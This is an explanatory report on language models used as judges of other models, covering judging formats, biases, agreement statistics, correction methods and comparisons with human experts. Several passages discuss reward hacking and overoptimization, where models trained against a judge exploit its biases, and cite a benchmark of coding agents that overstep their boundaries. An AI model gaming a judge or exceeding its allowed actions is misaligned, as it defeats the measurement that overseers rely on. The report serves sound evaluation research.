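# Language models as judges of other models: their biases and whether they can serve as a reference

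## What a language model judge is, and what it would mean to use one as the reference

A language model judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text that another language model wrote. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to help train new ones. Some researchers also treat a strong judge's verdicts as the correct answers when they test a cheaper metric or a weaker judge. A judge used this way is the reference, which means that its verdict counts as correct when another evaluator disagrees with it. Whether a language model can serve as the reference depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes and whether anyone can notice them.

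### What goes in and what comes out

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes a judge as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the item under evaluation, $C$ is the context supplied with it and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The context holds the instructions and the criteria, and usually the question that the item answers. The verdict can be a letter, a number or a list of yes-or-no marks, and many judges also write a short explanation. A judge of this plain kind runs no tests and looks nothing up. It has only the text in its prompt and whatever it retains from training.

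Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published a worked case with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. In shortened form, their prompt came to this:

> You are an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to the question below. Ignore the order of the answers and their length. Explain your comparison briefly, then output A, B, or C for a tie.

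Researchers had GPT-4 judge two answers to a question about the total cost of five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and chose B. The right total is $280, so both answers were wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question without the two answers, it got $280, and they concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled it. An evaluation script that keeps only the final letter would record a win for Assistant B.

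### Three formats

The bookshop prompt is an example of pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to one prompt and says which is better or calls a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues noted practical drawbacks to both. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 systems make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

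In rubric grading, someone writes a list of weighted criteria for each question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the total score. An answer earns the absolute weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids, and its score is that sum divided by the total of all the absolute weights, which gives a number between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give a weight of 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to listing warning signs, and −2 to naming a drug dose without knowing the patient's history. An answer that gives the advice, omits the signs and names no dose scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

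*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benchmarks of instruction following, research replication and medical chat now use rubrics. Rubrics are attractive because they replace one vague decision with several narrow ones, but the evidence that this improves verdicts is mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys who compared answers in pairs recovered the order of the answers' levels almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely recovered it. An automatic grader using GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs than when it used the rubric. On US exams, though, a pairwise judge with the rubric in its prompt did about as well as ordinary rubric grading, so comparing pairs is not always better.

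Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a sample solution that the judge reads alongside the answer it is evaluating. (A reference answer is a text in the prompt, whereas "the reference" in this report is an evaluator.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including a reference answer for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, and scores the candidate on ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to terminology.

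A reference answer can help a judge a lot. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases. The failures fell to 6 when they told GPT-4 to solve the problem first within the same prompt, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and then put its solution into the judging prompt as the reference answer. Ten questions is a very small sample, and a judge can only supply its own reference answer for problems it can solve.

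### From word overlap to GPT-4

Before language models could judge text, automatic evaluation often meant counting shared words. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, score a text by how many words and short phrases it shares with one a person wrote. Both take little compute and give the same result every time. They work poorly when good answers can be worded very differently. For example, "borrowing costs went up" and "the bank raised its interest rate" have no words in common. Most open-ended questions to a chatbot also come without a human-written answer to compare against.

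In 2023 several groups tried using language models in place of human raters. Zheng and colleagues tested this systematically with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. This result did much to make the practice respectable.

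Cost explains much of the later use of language model judges. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained smaller models to act as judges, obtained 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts for about $4,000, or four cents each. By comparison, the 58 people who rated answers for MT-Bench, most of them graduate students, produced about 3,000 votes in total. Speed also matters, because a team that evaluates its model every few hours during training cannot wait for people to read the answers.

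It is also hard to get the same experts again when new models need grading. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human experts grade models on the decision tasks of European executives, notes as a limitation that once an organisation loses access to those experts, nobody can extend the benchmark to newer models without repeating the whole study. Even then, a new group of experts would produce different numbers.

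Developers soon extended the use of judges from ranking chatbots to training models. *Agent-as-a-Judge* recounts that judges' verdicts now serve as rewards and as filters for synthetic data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or correct its errors with rules of thumb, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts.

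### Weaker and stronger evaluators

The available evaluators can be roughly ranked by cost and trust. Word-overlap metrics and reward models are the cheapest. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and it outputs a score. Next comes a small judge, then a frontier judge, which uses one of the most capable models of its day. Human experts rank above that, and checkable outcomes, such as a proved answer or a program that passes its tests, rank highest.

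Researchers usually test an evaluator against one ranked above it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, and checked the results with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. For tasks such as medical advice, there is often no checkable outcome, so only people rank above a frontier judge. If nobody can afford to hire them, the judge becomes the reference by default.

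This checking is needed because of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect more exactly as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

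They distinguish four variants. In the mildest, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, and whoever picks the highest-scoring answers also picks lucky ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the loss for normally distributed quality $X$ and independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

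$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of every extra point is real. Quality still rises with the score, only more slowly than the score suggests.

The remaining variants can do more damage. Selection can push answers into a region where score and quality are no longer correlated. Someone can change the score without changing the quality, as when a teacher alters grades. An agent with its own goals can also exploit the measure. True quality can then fall while the proxy score keeps rising, which is how *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization.

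This failure shows up when a stronger evaluator grades the same answers and disagrees with the proxy. The proxy's scores alone don't reveal it, because they keep improving. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the stronger evaluator, because enough human labels would have been too expensive, and treated its scores as true by definition. Yang and colleagues used their more expensive judge, and its scores started to drop while the cheap judge's were still climbing.

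This comparison depends on the accuracy of the stronger evaluator. If both evaluators overrate confident prose, both scores rise and no gap opens. The stronger evaluator's own errors can also create a gap. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in their stronger judge could not have produced what they saw, since it would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They also concede that the two curves alone cannot rule out errors that change as the trained model changes. They write that their stronger judge "is not ground truth", and Mahmoud and colleagues give the same warning about their panel of three frontier judges.

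The order may not have a top. Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that there is no true set of human values to find, and that we can only compare one inferred set with another. Extending that claim to arithmetic or code would go too far, but it seems close to right for a quality like helpfulness, since two careful experts can disagree about the same answer without either being mistaken.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

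To say how far two evaluators disagree, researchers mostly report the agreement rate, the share of items on which both give the same verdict. The number means little without knowing how often they would agree by luck. Two evaluators who toss coins between A and B agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each label. If a judge and an expert agree on 82% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which means their agreement is 64% of the way from chance to perfect. The number of possible verdicts also affects kappa because it changes the chance rate. If ties are a third verdict and all three are equally common, chance agreement falls to one third, and the same 82% gives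 a kappa of 0.73.

Kappa can also mislead. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, found near-zero and even negative kappa for some judges that agreed with people on most runs. Violations were rare in that benchmark, and when one label dominates, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. If two evaluators each answer "no violation" 95% of the time, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and an agreement rate of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. *Judging the Judges* (2024) objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each evaluator gives each label, which partly removes the difference between a strict judge and a lenient one, even though that difference is one of the things we want to measure.

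Correlation is weaker evidence than either statistic. A judge that marks every answer one point too low correlates perfectly with the experts but never agrees with them, so *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter and then applies kappa.

It is good practice to report both agreement and kappa, alongside the same figures for pairs of humans. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does this for a judge that labels rule violations in model responses. Agreement was 86.7% and kappa was 0.71 between the judge and humans, compared with 88.9% and 0.76 between humans. Because both statistics stay the same when the two evaluators are swapped, they measure only how much the evaluators disagree, and someone has to decide on other grounds which one made the error.

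### Four conditions for a reference

When would it be reasonable to decide in the judge's favour? The four conditions below are a working test and not an established standard in the field. They are easier to state with a formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which splits a judge's score into true quality, a bias $B$ that depends on the answer, and random noise $\epsilon$:

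$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

1. The judge's errors are smaller than the differences it must settle. Noise averages out over many questions, but bias does not. Take two systems whose true averages are 2 points apart on a 100-point scale. If the judge overrates the weaker system by 3 points and scores the stronger one correctly, the ranking comes out wrong no matter how long the test is. The same judge would do perfectly well for systems 20 points apart.

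2. The errors do not depend on who wrote the answer or how it looks. A judge that overrates every system by 3 points still ranks them correctly. A judge that overrates only some of them may not, and the best-known biases are of this kind: position bias (a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt), verbosity bias (for the longer answer) and self-preference (for the judge's own answers).

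3. The errors do not grow when developers train systems against the judge. In the formula, the average of $B$ must not rise as training goes on. A judge can look accurate on ordinary answers and still fail here, because training keeps producing new kinds of answers and rewards whichever ones the judge overrates.

4. Somebody can check the judge against something other than another judge, such as expert verdicts, a test suite or a proof. Without that, the claim that its errors are small rests on one model agreeing with another.

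A study can fall short of the last condition even when experts take part. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used 54 code-quality cases, of which human experts scored 15 and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the study's agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model, as the paper discloses. Mahmoud and colleagues did better on this point by comparing each of their three frontier judges with human graders in medicine and science. They found agreement within the range that human graders reach with each other on similar benchmarks.

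## Statistical theory: what a high agreement rate does and does not guarantee

Developers usually defend a judge by citing its agreement rate with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even a rate above 80%, which sounds high enough to rank models by, guarantees very little. The argument uses only probabilities, so it holds for any judge model and prompt, and for crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

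### Agreement and score error

Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong and that the judge marks it one way or the other. ("Right" can also mean that the answer beat a rival's answer or that it was safe.) Three numbers then describe how the judge treats one model:

- $b$ is the model's true score, the share of its answers that are right.
- $p$ is the judge's true positive rate, the share of right answers that it marks right.
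- $q$ is the judge's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong.

The judge agrees with the truth when it passes a right answer, which happens for a share $bp$ of all answers, or fails a wrong one, which happens for a share $(1-b)q$. So

$$\text{agreement} = bp + (1-b)q.$$

The score that the judge gives the model is the share of answers it passes, rightly or wrongly, which is $bp + (1-b)(1-q)$. Subtracting the true score $b$ leaves the score error:

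$$\text{score error} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)b.$$

The first term is the share of all answers that the judge passes by mistake, and the second is the share that it fails by mistake. Both kinds of mistake lower agreement. In the score, though, they cancel, and how much they cancel can differ from one model to the next. Here are two made-up models with the same judge:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
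| True score ($b$) | 60% | 64% |
| True positive rate ($p$) | 90% | 85% |
| True negative rate ($q$) | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong answers passed, as a share of all answers | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Right answers failed, as a share of all answers | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Agreement | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Score error | +6.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Score from the judge | 66.0% | 63.4% |

Model B is 4 points better than Model A, but the judge scores Model A 2.6 points higher. The two agreement rates are almost identical, so comparing them would not reveal the reversed ranking.

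The ranking reverses because $p$ and $q$ differ between the two models. If the judge had the same $p$ and $q$ for Model B as for Model A, Model B would have scored 68.4% and come out ahead. The judge's score equals $(p+q-1)b + (1-q)$. With fixed $p$ and $q$, this rises with $b$ whenever $p + q$ is above 1, so a judge that meets this condition and has the same error rates for every model will rank them correctly if the test is long enough.

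A judge can rank models correctly even if it is often wrong about individual answers. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The judge had the right answer to only 60% of the questions and a random wrong answer to the rest, yet it ranked the models almost perfectly. A much more accurate judge can rank models less well if, for instance, style bias makes it accept more of the wrong answers from some models, which lowers $q$ for those models only.

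### How large the score error can be

The two kinds of mistake add up to the disagreement rate, and the score error is the difference between them. The error is therefore largest when every mistake goes in the same direction, and it then equals the disagreement rate. Dorner and colleagues state as a proposition that a judge with agreement rate $r$ can have a score error of up to $1-r$ in either direction. An error of $+(1-r)$ is possible exactly when $b \le r$, because the model then has enough wrong answers for the judge to pass. An error of $-(1-r)$ is possible exactly when $1-b \le r$, because the model then has enough correct answers for the judge to fail.

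If a judge's agreement rate is $r$, the score it gives a model is off by at most $1-r$. With the 85% agreement that Dorner and colleagues cite for GPT-4 and experts on MT-Bench, a score could be up to 15 points too high or too low. Because one model's score could be too high while another's is too low, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, or 30 points in this case. Leading models often differ by a few points at most. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a correct ranking would require agreement above 99% on every model.

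This is a worst case. Real judges make both kinds of mistake, and these can cancel. In the table above, disagreement of about 18% produced an error of 6 points in one case and less than 1 point in another. The agreement rate does not show how much of the error has cancelled.

Agreement can also be due entirely to chance. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge marks a random 90% of its answers as right, the judge agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, the same rate as for Model A. The 90% score the judge gives the model is correct on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. Dorner and colleagues proved that cases like this exist at every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

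Cohen's kappa is zero for the random judge. Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement, the average of $p$ and $q$, which is 50% for the random judge and 80% for the judge in the table.

### Grading models that are better than the judge

The worst rankings can arise when the models are better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, when the judge's own answers are the answer key. They call a model strictly better than the judge if it gets every question right that the judge gets right, plus some others. On those others, the judge's key is wrong, so the judge marks the model's right answers wrong. When the model and the judge are both wrong, they must have chosen the same answer, because there is only one wrong answer, so the judge marks it right.

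If the judge's accuracy is $a$ and a strictly better model's accuracy is $b$, the model scores $a + (1-b)$, so its score falls by one point for each point of accuracy it gains. With a judge that is 80% accurate, a model with 85% accuracy scores 95%, a model with 90% scores 90%, and a perfect model scores 80%, so the judge ranks the three models in reverse order of accuracy.

Few models are strictly better than another in this sense. However, Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers which found that, for the most part, the better of two is better question by question and not only on average. They also give two illustrations from MMLU, where questions have four options and two models can be wrong in different ways:

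- GPT-4, with 84% accuracy, supplied the answer key. Dorner and colleagues used it to grade Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious improved versions, which they made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers into right ones. The ranking by GPT-4's key was badly distorted.
- Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta with 79% accuracy, supplied the key for the ten models with the best MMLU results on the HELM leaderboard in July 2024. All ten were real models. The ranking was not fully reversed, but it was far from the true one.

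These judges answered the questions themselves and never read the other models' reasoning, so the results are most relevant to judges that work out their own solution and then compare it with the answer being judged. GPT-4 did this when Zheng and colleagues told it to solve the mathematics problem first. A judge may do better when it has a trusted reference answer, or when mistakes are easy to spot in a written solution.

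### Correcting a judge with a small set of true labels

If the trouble is an unknown score error, one remedy is to measure it. The best-known way is prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023. It combines a large number $N$ of answers that only the judge has marked with a small number $n$ that have both the judge's verdict $\tilde{s}$ and a true label $s$ (each 1 for right and 0 for wrong):

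$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Suppose a judge marks 66% of a model's 100,000 answers as correct. Experts then label 1,000 other answers from the same model and find 61% of them correct, while the judge marks 67% of them as correct. The judge overestimated the model's accuracy by 6 points on these answers, so the corrected score is 66 − 6 = 60%.

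This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The expected value of the first sum is the judge's average score, and the expected value of the second is the true score minus the judge's average score. Adding the two cancels the judge's average and leaves the true score, whatever $p$ and $q$ are. This requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation, from the same model.

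An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, because the correction uses only $n$ labels. If the judge's verdicts are poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the plain average of the true labels. A method called PPI++ takes a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight $\lambda$ on the corrected one, and chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. At the best value of $\lambda$, the result is never less precise than the average of the labels alone.

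The precision it adds depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Think of each true label as a part that can be predicted from the verdict plus a remainder. The predictable part accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance. With unlimited verdicts, we know the average of that part exactly, so the $n$ labels only have to pin down the remainder:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{b}) = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}$$

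The average of the labels alone has variance $\mathrm{Var}(s)/n$. The judge has therefore made $n$ labels as good as $n/(1-\rho^2)$, a gain of $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

With $\rho = 0.6$, the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.5625, so 1,000 labels are worth about 1,560. The correlation for Model B in the table above is almost the same, at 0.598, and the standard error of its score would fall from about 1.5 points to 1.2. That is a worthwhile saving if each label takes an expert ten minutes, but experts still have to do most of the labelling. For 1,000 labels to be worth 10,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. More verdicts from the same judge cannot make up for a low correlation, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number of them.

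Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method beats the tuned version when the verdicts and labels are yes-or-no, the samples are random, and the method ignores the content of the individual questions.

### The factor-of-two limit

Their main theorem covers models at least as good as the judge. If

$$0.5 \le \text{agreement} \le b,$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the gain is at most 2. In other words, when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades, it can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

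The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's true score. On questions with two possible answers, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy, so the theorem compares the accuracy of two models. For other tasks, Dorner and colleagues treat the comparison as fair only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The limit arises because a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can wrongly fail as many answers as it correctly fails. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. In the most favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer, so its only mistakes are the 10% of answers that are right but that it marks as wrong. It therefore marks 20% of the answers as wrong, and half of those are actually right. The gain is then 1.8.

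The gain approaches 2 only when both the judge and the model are nearly perfect. For models that are strictly better than the judge on two-option questions, Dorner and colleagues put the limit at 1.125, so 1,000 labels become equivalent to at most 1,125.

They then calculated the best possible gain on real data. On MMLU it was often well below 2. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the ground truth, it came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. The data come from 2023 and 2024 models, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models' age, and a new frontier model may well be better than every judge available at its release.

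### Where the limit does not apply

Many people use a frontier model to grade a much weaker one, a case the theorem does not cover. With yes-or-no verdicts over the whole of MMLU, Dorner and colleagues saw gains above 2 only when the leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a small and far less accurate model.

They also proved a more general limit for judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes at least $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most $2/\epsilon$. With half as many mistakes, a judge could make 1,000 labels as useful as up to 4,000, and with a tenth as many, up to 20,000. A company that runs a small model to save money and checks it with a far stronger one could therefore save a lot of expert time.

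But these are upper limits, and the gain can fall far short of them even when the judge is much better than the model it evaluates. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest. Models A and B in the table also fall outside the theorem, because the judge's agreement of about 82% is well above their true scores, but their gains are only about 1.6.

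The limit also may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose the best model solves 40% of a set of hard problems, and a judge with the official solutions marks answers correctly 95% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is far above the model's score, so the theorem does not apply to it, even if the judge could not have solved the problems itself. Dorner and colleagues mention such tasks as an exception, along with tasks that have enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

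More detailed verdicts also help a little. Dorner and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdicts of the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, with the probability it assigned to the other model's answer. This raised the gain in every case. The gain rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker.

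Another option is to divide the test into subjects and correct each one separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in a subject such as chemistry. In practice, the gain rarely exceeded 2. It did so in 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, and in only one when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

A team that can afford 1,000 human labels can use them to measure the judge's error rates and then let the judge grade everything, or it can have people grade 1,000 of the model's answers and leave the judge out. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the first option gives the more precise result.

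Their correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It reverses the formula for the judge's score:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\text{judge's score} + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

For Model A this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60, the true score. In practice $p$ and $q$ are unknown, so people have to label a calibration set of answers to estimate them.

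The Rogan-Gladen correction has one clear advantage over prediction-powered inference. It still works if the calibration set has a different share of right answers from the test set, provided that $p$ and $q$ are the same in both. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$ and a model with a true score of 50%. The judge overrates this model by 10 points, but in a calibration set with only 25% right answers it overrates by 20 points. Prediction-powered inference would therefore subtract 20 points instead of 10 and give 40% on average, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 50%.

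The disadvantage is lower precision. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers ($p = q$), and has graded an unlimited number of them, its corrected score beats human labels alone only when

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2} < b(1-b).$$

The right-hand side is largest when the model's true score is 50%, and even then $q$ must be above about 0.854. With $q = 0.9$, the corrected judge is better than human labels for true scores between roughly 17% and 83%. Outside that range, human labels are better because the variance of a simple average is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

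Lee and colleagues then checked whether seven current judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were in the favourable region. They used Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open model from 2023, and treated users' votes as the truth. None of the seven was in the region, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer.

This finding depends on the task. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbots, GPT-4.1-mini was already inside the favourable region when it estimated GPT-4's win rate. The finding also depends on treating the votes as correct, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no disagreement among people. Judges released since the tests may also be inside the favourable region.

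These judges can still be useful despite this finding. With unlimited verdicts, the formulas above imply that the Rogan-Gladen correction makes $n$ labels worth $n\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. That is exactly $n$ fewer than with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, because Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to measure the judge, not to evaluate the model directly. For Model B, 1,000 labels would be worth about 560 with Rogan-Gladen and 1,560 with the tuned method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that the tuned version is the most precise possible for yes-or-no labels.

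The Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone only if $\rho^2$ is above one half, and the theorem of Dorner and colleagues rules that out for any judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A judge below this threshold can still increase the effective size of a set of human labels, but by less than a factor of two.

Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from 2023 by their Chatbot Arena win rates and repeated this over 100 random splits of the data, with 10% of the human votes used for calibration. They counted how often each method put all six in the right order:

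| Judge | Share of votes for calibration | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave close to the right order, so the correction mostly added noise when there were few labels, but it helped when there were four times as many. A small calibration set also leaves each score very uncertain. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

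### Using one correction for several models

Labelling a new calibration set for every model is expensive. The Rogan-Gladen formula can instead reuse $p$ and $q$ from a single calibration set, but this is only safe if the judge has the same $p$ and $q$ for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when they differ between models.

In the made-up example, if we measure the judge's error rates on Model A and use them to correct Model B's score, that score becomes (0.634 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 55.7%. Model A then appears to lead by 4.3 points, up from 2.6 before the correction, although Model B is really 4 points better. The correction divides by $p + q - 1$, which enlarges the effect of any mismatch in the error rates, and the distortion grows as that number gets smaller.

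Fiedler calls this number $J$, after the statistician W. J. Youden, and recommends reporting it for each model before trusting any corrected score. In one of the simulations, $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction gave a larger error than the raw verdicts. Fiedler also notes that a shared correction can fail even when the models have similar values of $J$. Model A and Model B both have a $J$ of 0.60, and the shared correction still puts them in the wrong order.

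Fiedler found the same problem in real data when comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges' error rates were fairly similar for both models in mathematics but very different in biology, where Mistral Large as judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using a shared correction in biology put the entire confidence interval for the difference between the models on the wrong side of zero, so a reader would have concluded that the worse model was better.

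Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it normally uses labeled answers from the model under evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between groups of answers. But somebody has to label answers from two models to find out whether a judge treats them alike, and Fiedler points out that this takes back part of the labeling work that a shared correction would save.

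## Comparisons with human experts

Every correction in the last section needs a set of true labels, which for legal advice or research reports must come from experts in the field. Even if a judge agrees with these experts about as often as they agree with each other, that isn't enough to show that it can replace them. As the last section showed, a judge with a high agreement rate can still have a large score error, and the comparison with human agreement has other problems.

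### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The comparison became popular with MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and each human rater judged answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions. The researchers called the raters experts because most were graduate students, but the questions covered subjects from mathematics to roleplay, so a rater was not necessarily an expert on a given question.

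GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They then calculated agreement in two ways, first with ties as a third possible verdict and then using only the comparisons in which both sides picked a winner:

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included, first turn | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties included, second turn | 66% | 67% | 33% |
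| Ties left out, first turn | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties left out, second turn | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The well-known figure of more than 80% comes from the lower two rows of the table, which leave out ties and so drop about a third of the comparisons, presumably the hardest ones. If the table's chance rates are right, GPT-4's kappa with a human is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. GPT-4 agrees with a human about as well as a second human does in both cases, but the 80% figure makes the task look easier than it was.

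Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better than they are. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's early model Claude-v1 agreed with users 84% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, agreement was 53% for Claude-v1 and 64% for GPT-4. Claude-v1 reached a clear verdict less often, and excluding ties removes every case where it didn't reach one.

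The average also mixes easy pairs with hard ones. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates. A developer comparing this week's version of a chatbot with last week's will probably see agreement near 70%.

It may seem odd that GPT-4 agreed with humans more often than they agreed with each other. A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose that for each question there is one verdict that most people would give (the consensus), and that each rater independently gives it with probability $a$. Two raters agree if both follow the consensus or both depart from it:

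$$\text{human–human agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

For two human raters to agree 81% of the time, $a$ has to be about 0.89. A judge that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with individual raters 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% corresponds to following the consensus on about 94% of questions. These numbers are only rough because real questions differ in difficulty. Still, a judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other just by following the consensus more consistently than a single person does.

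### Judges and specialists

Several comparisons from 2026 used raters trained in the relevant field. In law, *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model judge on open-ended questions about Chinese law, some from real users and some in the style of the judicial examination. Three legal experts and the judge used the same rubrics to decide whether an answer met each criterion.

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build the spreadsheets that bankers use to value a company or plan a takeover. Finance professionals needed 18 hours on average for one of these tasks. Graders with finance degrees, supervised by a finance analyst, scored the agents' spreadsheets.

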